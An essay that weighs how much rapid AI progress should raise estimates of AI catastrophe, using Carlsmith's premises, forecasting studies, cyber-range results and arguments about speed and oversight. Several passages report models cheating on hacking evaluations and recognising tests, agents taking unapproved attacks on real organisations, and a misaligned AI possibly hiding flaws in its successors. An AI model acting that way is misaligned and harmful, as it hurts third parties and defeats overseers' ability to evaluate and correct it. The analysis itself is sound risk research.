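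The ratio depends heavily on what people expect to happen in the worlds without a catastrophe. AI stalls in some of these worlds, and in others it becomes very powerful and things go well. Suppose fast progress up to 2026 had a probability of 60% in any world where AI eventually becomes very powerful, whether or not a catastrophe follows, and 10% in any world where it stalls. A person who thinks AI stalls in half of the safe worlds gives fast progress a probability of 35% across all of them. Her ratio is 60/35, or about 1.7, which raises her estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 8.3%. If she thinks AI stalls in only a tenth of the safe worlds, the ratio is 60/55, and her estimate rises from 5% to 5.4%. Fast progress therefore changes the risk estimates of people who always expected powerful AI the least, unless they also think that speed itself does harm, which would make the ratio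 larger.

Whatever likelihood ratio a person chooses, she can't apply it in full to every new record, because mathematics scores, time horizons and revenue have risen largely for the same reasons. Once she has counted one of them, the others are less surprising, and their ratios should be closer to 1. If she treated ten records as independent and gave each a ratio of 2, her estimate of the risk would rise from 5% to 98%.

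### Carlsmith's six premises

Few people can judge such a ratio directly. It is easier to split the route to catastrophe into steps and ask which of them the pace affects. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) splits one such route into steps, in which AI systems take power that nobody meant them to have. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and can predict fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve.

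Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true. Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate probabilities for the same premises. Carlsmith published their combined estimates from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

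| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
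| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith went no higher than 80% on the premise about incentives because collections of specialised programs might do most useful work without forming a system that plans. He settled on 40% for the third premise because developers can't directly control what a trained system aims at, but ordinary testing should reveal many dangerous tendencies and researchers had about fifty years to make progress. On the fifth, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from the complete disempowerment of humanity.

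Rapid AI progress bears most directly on the first premise. By late 2026 a reader could reasonably put it close to 100%, since models now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations and agents plan and carry out long pieces of work. With the first term set to 1, the chain becomes:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.079

The total rises from about 5% to about 8%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.6. In this argument, even certainty that such systems are feasible can't raise the total above about 8% unless a later premise also changes.

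The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises but reached a much lower overall probability. They disagreed with him mostly about whether failures would be very damaging and whether people could contain them. They also gave the last premise only 40%, though Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, put the total far higher than Carlsmith did, at above 77%. The Alignment Newsletter lists Soares's shorter timelines among his main disagreements with Carlsmith, but here too they account for little of the gap. Soares gave the first premise 85% and combined the rest into two steps of 95% each. Using Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise would lower Soares's total only to about 59%, while using 85% would raise Carlsmith's to about 7%.

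#### How the later terms could move

Small changes to the probabilities of several later premises can together make a large difference to the overall probability. If the first premise is certain, raising the third from 40% to 60%, the fourth from 65% to 80% and the fifth from 40% to 55% increases the overall probability from 8% to 20%. Competition between developers might raise these probabilities, and AI that helps with safety research might lower them.

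An early arrival date could also change Carlsmith's later terms without any such mechanism, because they are averages over every arrival date up to 2070. If the systems arrive in 2027, researchers lose most of the fifty years he allowed for alignment, and something could go wrong in any of the 43 years left before the deadline. The 8% estimate follows from learning only that the systems are feasible by 2070, so someone who learns that they are feasible by 2027 has to reconsider the other numbers too.

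In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Certainty about the first premise, which he had put at 65%, would have raised it only to about 8%. He later explained that his original figures implied he would be about 92% confident of avoiding an existential catastrophe if such systems did exist. When he imagined actually facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If he left the first premise at 65%, a total of 10% would put the risk from such systems, once feasible, at about 15%, roughly double what his original figures implied. The revision was therefore mainly a correction to the later premises.

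#### How much weight the numbers can bear

Carlsmith describes his probabilities as unstable. His low and high guesses for each premise gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. The rise from 5% to 8% is smaller than that variation.

A long chain of premises may also bias the estimate downwards. People can forget to assume the earlier premises when they judge a later one, and they may be reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. The superforecasters' figures suggest that this matters, since their probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2% but their direct estimate of the whole was 1%. Part of the gap may arise because multiplying group medians doesn't generally give the median of the individual totals. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises and again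 got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of six.

His total also leaves out misuse and every other route to catastrophe, so an estimate of all existential risk from AI should be higher. Estimating the risk from engineered pathogens would require a different chain, and the pace of progress might affect more of its terms.

### Catastrophe ever and catastrophe soon

How much fast progress changes a risk estimate also depends on the period the estimate covers. Suppose a person gives very powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. She thinks that whenever it arrives, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe soon afterwards. Fast progress then persuades her to raise the chance of arrival this century to 95% and within ten years to 60%.

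| Period | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Next ten years | 2% | 6% |
| This century | 9% | 9.5% |

Her estimate of the risk over the next ten years has tripled and her estimate for the century has hardly changed, although she is no more pessimistic about what powerful AI would do. If she tells a friend that recent progress has made her much more worried, the friend can't tell whether she means the risk over ten years or over the century.

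Real forecasts have this shape too. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, the domain experts' median probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity was 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%. If an expert with the median view decided that everything would happen twenty years earlier and changed nothing else, her figure for 2030 would rise fourteenfold, from 0.35% to 5%, while her figure for 2100 would rise only to her previous figure for 2120.

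Someone deciding whether to start a ten-year research programme on alignment needs to know how much time is left, even if the date doesn't affect the overall chance of disaster. The overall chance matters more to someone asking whether humanity should build such systems at all.

### Progress that people already expected

In the essay he wrote after GPT-4's release, Carlsmith considered someone who expects AI to keep improving and isn't yet very worried. If she is consistent, the probability she gives to catastrophe today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

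His example used GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and that she would then put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%. If it isn't, she would put it at 10%. Her probability now should be:

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

She can reasonably predict that she will probably become more worried. Her estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so the expected change is zero.

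Carlsmith warns about a mistake made earlier, while GPT-6 is still remote. She may guess then that a scary-smart model would put her estimate at only 20%, which makes her current estimate 18%. When the model arrives, her estimate jumps to 50%, even though the model is only as capable as she expected and so gives her no reason for such a large change. If 50% is the right reaction, her estimate should have been 42% all along, and in this sense a person who expects to be more worried later should be more worried now.

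She could also lose money this way. While she still expects to be at 20%, she would happily agree to sell, if the model turns out scary smart, a $30 ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because she thinks it would be worth $20. Once the model is out, she values the same ticket at $50 and still has to hand it over for $30. (Collecting on such a bet would be difficult, but the inconsistency is the same.)

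#### How far an observation can move an estimate

The same reasoning limits how much an estimate can rise. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be higher than their present one. More generally, if someone gave an observation a probability of q, seeing it can multiply their probability of catastrophe by at most 1/q. Someone who put that probability at 5% and was 90% sure that progress would be this fast can therefore rise to 5.6% at most.

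The less likely someone thought an outcome was, the more its occurrence can raise their estimate of risk. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, so the rules of probability would let them multiply their estimates of catastrophic risk by up to 43. Yudkowsky gave a similar outcome at least a 16% chance, so he could multiply his estimate by about six at most. Increases that large would be justified only if a catastrophe could not happen without the gold medal. Nobody thinks that an AI catastrophe requires a gold medal in 2025, so the justified change is much smaller.

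The rule applies equally to reassuring evidence. Carlsmith accepted that if higher estimates from the superforecasters would have raised his own, their lower estimates had to reduce it somewhat. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, however, and lowered his estimate only slightly. Likewise, anyone who treats fast progress as a sign of danger should be able to say how much a stall would have reassured them.

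#### When growing worry is consistent

Carlsmith borrowed another example from Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers. A passenger on a boat going down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. One mile along, there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. If she sees no sign, her risk rises to 10%, though she will still most likely survive. She can say in advance that her risk will probably rise in this way.

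Carlsmith's six premises work the same way. On his original numbers, there was a 65% chance of learning that the systems are feasible, which would raise the overall risk estimate to 7.9%, and a 35% chance of learning that they aren't, which would reduce it to zero. A reader who adopted those numbers in 2021 should have expected to grow more worried, but only up to about 8%. If her estimate is now 50%, she has either learned something about the later premises or decided that she was wrong about them.

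### Gut feelings and mistaken models

One objection is that future fear may be a poor guide to risk. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will feel close to death once the plane takes off, but this gives her no reason to raise her estimate of the chance of a crash today. Carlsmith accepts this. Deciding whether to defer to a future reaction takes judgement, and he tends to trust his later self about AI because he will have seen more by then.

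He also gives examples of his gut reacting to things he already knew. In 2023 he read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters in a simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party. Afterwards he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such experiments were coming, and he had agreed. Since the experiment was no surprise, the feeling must have come from seeing a concrete example.

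Familiarity can also have the opposite effect. People who would once have found a machine with an Olympiad gold medal alarming may feel calm when it arrives, because the rest of their lives feels the same. So a person's first reaction to a new model, whether alarm or calm, isn't reliable by itself. She can check it by asking what the model did that she hadn't expected, and whether that makes any of the later steps towards catastrophe more likely. If she can't think of anything unexpected, she should change her estimate only if she now believes the old one was wrong.

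A second objection is that the argument assumes people have a complete and consistent set of probabilities, and nobody does. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next American president will be a potato. She answers one in 10⁵⁰, thinks again and says one in 10⁴⁰. Her estimate has risen ten-billion-fold without any evidence, and it would be silly to hold her to the first number. He treats estimates of AI risk the same way. When his own estimate was 5%, he should have thought it less than 50% likely that it would ever double, but it more than doubled within about a year. He doubts that he received enough evidence in that time to justify the change, and says it is better to admit a mistake than to keep a bad estimate for the sake of consistency.

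The argument therefore doesn't imply that someone's new estimate is too high just because her old one was low. But it does affect how other people should interpret her change of mind. If she went from 1% to 20% because she had never thought seriously about the question before, the change isn't evidence that fast progress is dangerous, even if a new model prompted her to think.

Uncertainty about one's view of AI can also make the pace stronger evidence. Suppose a person is 90% confident that today's AI is a shallow technology with little future, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% if so. She gives 10% to the view that it will lead to very general and powerful systems, and puts the risk at 20% in that case. Her overall estimate is about 2.5%. If the progress since 2022 was five times as probable on the second view as on the first, her odds against the second view fall from 9:1 to 9:5.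 Its probability rises to about 36%, and her estimate of the risk rises to about 7.5%.

The pace of progress has tripled her estimate, though it provides no evidence about how a powerful system would behave. Her low estimate was based on a theory of AI that made bad predictions, so it is reasonable for her to trust the estimate less. The same progress would barely change the estimate of someone who already held the second view, whether he thought the risk from powerful systems was 20% or 1%.

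A long series of revisions in the same direction doesn't prove that a person is careless. One reader of Carlsmith's essay compared such revisions to market forecasts of interest rates, which can seem to drift predictably for years. Someone learning about a trend as it slowly changes may revise in the same direction many times, and the pattern may be obvious only in hindsight.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

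People rarely record in advance how they would respond to a new AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters did so, for a much smaller catastrophe than extinction. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

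The participants then considered 13 scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that language models had reached a particular capability. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% without any conditions and at 1.5% if AI reached this level. The generalists' answers were similar. The experts' estimates imply a likelihood ratio of about 5 for this capability as evidence of risk.

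Most participants didn't expect AI to match a top team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Models had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The original numbers are reasonably consistent. A forecaster could expect the capability to raise the risk fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, only if they gave it at most a 20% chance of arriving by the date in the scenario, and most of them thought it was years away. The pace was therefore a real surprise, and the forecasters had said in advance how much such a surprise would change their estimates. Taken at face value, their answers imply that they should have raised their estimate for 2028 to about 1.5%.

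That figure may be somewhat unreliable, because the experts gave it for an event they considered unlikely, and people may think less carefully about such events. They may also have assumed that a model able to pass the test would be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 was. If so, o3 passed early partly because the test was easier than they thought, and the estimate of risk should rise by less than the figure implies.

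#### What safeguards did to the forecasts

The participants also considered a more direct danger, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that case at 1.25%. The figure fell to 0.4% if governments also required makers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders, and AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards. The experts estimated this reduction for the influenza scenario, so one can't simply subtract it from the 1.5% for the virology test. But they did think policy could offset most of the danger from a capability.

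Because these risks are annual, an early arrival can increase the total risk as well as bring it forward. Suppose a capability arrives seven years early and raises the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% for those seven years. The chance of at least one such epidemic in that time rises from about 2% to 10%. If safeguards kept the annual risk at 0.4%, the chance would be just under 3%. Early arrival doesn't increase the total in the example of powerful AI with a single 10% risk on arrival, because that risk is the same whenever the AI arrives.

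#### A later trial

A separate survey asked forecasters to predict a different kind of evidence, the results of a laboratory trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some could use language models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete all three core tasks, and 12% of the others. In fact, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of the others completed them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

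Before the results, the 77 forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again: 26 had lowered their estimates, 30 had left them unchanged and nine had raised them, and the median was 0.2%. The survey had different participants from the 2025 study and also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage, so its 0.3% doesn't show that the earlier experts ignored the virology result. But it does show why the kind of evidence matters. AI had passed a difficult written test years early, which suggested a higher risk, while a trial of practical help found less than forecasters expected, which suggested a lower one.

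Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how they would estimate the outbreak risk if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the estimated risk. The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters in the earlier study had been similarly confident that the virology result was years away.

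## Arguments that fast progress raises the risk

The forecasters in those studies could explain how a given capability might lead to an epidemic. Anyone who argues that the pace of progress is dangerous needs a similar link between speed and harm. People have proposed five such links: there is less time to prepare, testing falls behind, dangerous abilities arrive early, AI research could move faster than people can oversee it, and a fast pace is a sign of careless competition.

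Some of these arguments concern speed, and others mostly concern how capable AI has become. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the same models arriving twenty years later, after slow and steady progress. If they would be much less dangerous then, speed itself adds to the risk, but if they would be about as dangerous, the danger comes from their capability and fast progress only makes it arrive sooner.

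### Less time to prepare

This argument assumes that preparation lowers the risk and that some preparation takes a roughly fixed amount of calendar time. If so, faster progress means that less of this preparation will be finished when dangerous systems arrive.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the risk of fast progress by imagining the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The danger arises because only technology speeds up. If people also thought and talked ten times as fast, the same history would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse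 compare the situation to living through the century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions can be slow even when everyone wants them to hurry. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

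Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues applied the argument to AI in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, May 2024). They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for frontier models in 2025. A few governments had begun to require such practices by law, but most of these practices were still voluntary.

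The European Union has meanwhile delayed duties that its AI Act puts on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had moved the first of these duties to 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that firms would need weren't ready.

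If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 22-fold during a 16-month delay. A horizon of 27 hours would become nearly 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks. At the old doubling time of seven months, they would have grown only about fivefold in that time.

The 22-fold figure shows how much can change during an ordinary legislative delay. It extrapolates a trend in checkable software tasks, and that trend may not last. It doesn't mean that AI will be 22 times as dangerous in December 2027. Nor does it show that the delay makes a catastrophe more likely, because the postponed duties mostly protect people from unfair or faulty decisions, and the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models in separate provisions.

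#### Whether preparation can speed up too

AI can also help people prepare. Suppose an alignment problem needs ten years of research at today's pace, and dangerous systems turn out to be four years away instead of ten. If AI makes the research two and a half times as fast, researchers will still finish in time. They may also work better when they can study powerful models than when they have to guess what those models will be like, so losing a year of research early on may matter less than losing a month just before dangerous systems arrive.

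AI is unlikely to speed up everything equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. Alignment research depends partly on judging arguments that no program can check, and models are still worse than people at this. Legislation would speed up even less, because AI can draft a bill in minutes but can't shorten a consultation or an election campaign. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that well-aligned, very capable AI could solve some of the problems that rapid change creates, but they expect other problems to arrive before such AI does.

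The claim is that faster progress would make good decisions harder, not that it would be worse overall than the usual pace. Speed itself matters only if people would have used the extra time that slower progress would give them. The European delay suggests that they sometimes wouldn't have been ready even with more time.

### Testing that falls behind

A test can show how capable a model is only if the model still fails parts of it. If models improve faster than evaluators can write harder tests, developers release each new model knowing less about its upper limits.

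This has happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps made a harder range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The range still separates those models from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, but it can't show how much harder a range they could solve.

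Suppose a test covers a range of difficulty equal to two doublings of the time horizon, and evaluators need five months to build the next one. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the test lasts 14 months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the test lasts about seven months, which is still long enough to build the next one. If it doubled every two months, the test would last only four months, and a single team would spend one month in five without a useful test. The team would also have to design each test for models that didn't exist when it started work.

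Saturated benchmarks also confused the debate about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that many early comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so the models looked about equal. Some comparisons also used scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Later, less saturated benchmarks showed that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning known software flaws into working attacks.

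AISI has found other reasons to distrust test results. It found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and models could solve harder tasks when it let them use more computation. The International AI Safety Report 2026 adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. These problems come mostly from how capable the models are, and a model that can recognise a test would be a problem even if its developers had built it slowly.

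#### What evaluators can still learn

When a model passes every test, its developer knows it is at least as capable as the tests require and can take precautions on that basis. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards more heavily, which didn't require an exact measurement of the model's abilities.

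Models also still have room to improve on some tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Precaution works only if the safeguards are strong enough for whatever the model can do, which is hard to confirm without knowing its upper limit. Testers may also have little time to find out. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release lasted four days and ended on 13 November, according to Constantin, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. AISI had time for 12 runs, but not to build a harder range after the model solved the existing one.

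Any test with a maximum score eventually becomes saturated. Slower progress would give evaluators more time to replace it, so this argument also depends largely on speed.

### Dangerous abilities that arrive early

A model can become good at hacking without being trained for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI considers the skill increasingly a by-product of general improvement in programming and working without help. Fast general progress may therefore produce such abilities before defenders are ready.

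AI hacking capabilities have already advanced faster than AISI expected. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then exceeded that trend. Task length would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second.

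#### AISI's results from April to December 2026

AISI's cyber ranges show the change most clearly.

| Reported | Range | Model | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| By June | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| By June | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
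| December | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. No model had completed it before April. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

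Zero Energy is a more demanding test, because AISI followed many recommended security practices and didn't deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and the median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The April tests also had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore show what an unrestricted model can do to an unwatched network, but not whether a user of the public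 version could break into a bank, where staff might notice a 15-hour intrusion.

#### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index to test whether Mythos Preview was a leap. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A defender who had extended the trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, but it came in April.

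That index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws that have already been found. Epoch AI was less sure how much Mythos Preview had improved at finding new ones. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may have found more flaws because they searched more. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners.

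*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, describes the discovery of unknown flaws as Mythos's most significant advance. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* argues that sceptics are right that the model isn't far ahead of GPT-5.5 on most hacking skills, but wrong about finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's explanation seems more careful, because a count of discovered flaws can't show whether the model was better or the search was bigger.

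#### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use the same models, and some got them first. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually finds 5 to 10 flaws a month in its own products, but found 75 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Human experts still had to help, as the title of Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) indicates. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. When Martin wrote, on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

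Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and mostly succeeded against organisations that had neglected basic precautions. So far AI has made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper but has not brought them close to catastrophe.

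Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more for a while, because defenders can't use it as freely. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, he quotes a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, roughly that attack is a technical problem and defence a political one. An attacker can run an agent on someone else's network and accept that it may break things, but a hospital can't take that risk with its own network.

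Defenders also have a limited head start. AISI found that open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap is six months and an organisation needs nine months to install all its security updates, it is exposed for three months. AISI's estimate covers progress only up to February 2026, and it warns that open models may take longer to match more recent jumps.

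In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that society's response should depend on a model's absolute ability and the trend, not on its lead over other models. Most of the cyber danger does come from absolute ability, because much of the world's software has had serious flaws for years and a model able to exploit them would be a threat whenever it arrived. The speed of progress mainly affects how many of those flaws people have fixed by then.

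Speed probably matters more for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because a company can send out a software update in days, whereas vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to reach everyone. 80,000 Hours warns more generally that automated research could produce weapons faster than people can build protections. AI's early success on the virology test was worrying for that reason, although the later laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices.

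### Research that outruns oversight

If AI systems take over AI research, progress could speed up while the people supervising the research work no faster than before. A flaw in one generation of these systems could then pass to the next before anyone noticed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why this could happen suddenly. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total amount of intellectual work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. For example, AI might start with 1% of the work, and its contribution might grow 21-fold a year (a 2,000% increase) while human effort grows by 4%.

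| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99 | 1 | 100 | |
| 1 | 103 | 21 | 124 | 1.2-fold |
| 2 | 107 | 441 | 548 | 4.4-fold |

The improvement would look modest after the first year, but a year later research effort would have more than quadrupled. The example exaggerates the growth because it assumes that AI's work is as useful as people's and that nothing else limits it. But it shows why a government that waits for clear signs of acceleration might have little time left to respond.

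AI companies would also make more progress during each safety review. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If progress had been ten times its former pace, the company would have advanced as far during the study as it used to in more than two years.

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be better at AI research than any human team during 2027, and they write that companies are "not on track to align" such a system. They think letting a misaligned system develop its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the finished model, so a company that slowed down to fix a problem might not be the only one with the system.

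Some evidence suggests that current models take drastic steps nobody approved. AISI reported that during a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. Its investigation examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through software that others rely on. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unapproved attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. These cases are evidence about what models tend to do, but they happened while people were still in charge of development, so they are better evidence about current capability and alignment than about the speed of progress.

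#### Whether the loop would run away

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. If AI labour has already doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of chips for experiments can't be as tight a limit as some economists thought. It could still become a tight limit later, and Davidson considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

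If chips do become the limit, supervisors would have more time between generations of models. They could also use AI to check the work of other AI systems, although they would need good reason to trust the checkers. A misaligned AI doing research would still be dangerous if development were slow, because it could hide flaws in its successors for years, but people would have more chances to catch it.

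This argument relies on speed more than the other four do, specifically on future acceleration. The pace since 2022 supports it only indirectly, because progress could have been just as fast without any research feedback loop. Evidence about the loop itself is more useful.

### Pace as a sign of competition

A company that fears a rival will overtake it has reason to buy more chips, release models sooner, and spend less time on testing or security. If weaker security lets someone steal a model, its haste has made misuse more likely, even though the company didn't intend it to. On this view, competition causes both the fast progress and the danger, rather than the progress causing the danger.

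Competition has at least affected what companies disclose. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be responsible, since speeding up rivals could increase the risk. But the redactions left governments and outside researchers without much of the evidence they need to judge how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating.

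A rival can also limit what one company's caution achieves. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and by mid-May Axios had reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing attacks. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was better at writing attacks. Even so, if a rival catches up within months, holding back a model gives defenders only those months.

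Neither case shows a company skipping a safety test to get ahead. Anthropic gave up early sales when it restricted its best model, and OpenAI strengthened its tests of safeguards before it was certain that Astra needed them. Companies may also compete on safety, because a serious accident would drive away customers and lead to regulation. Progress can also be fast for reasons unrelated to rivalry, such as a good new training method, so a well-funded laboratory with no competitors might move quickly too.

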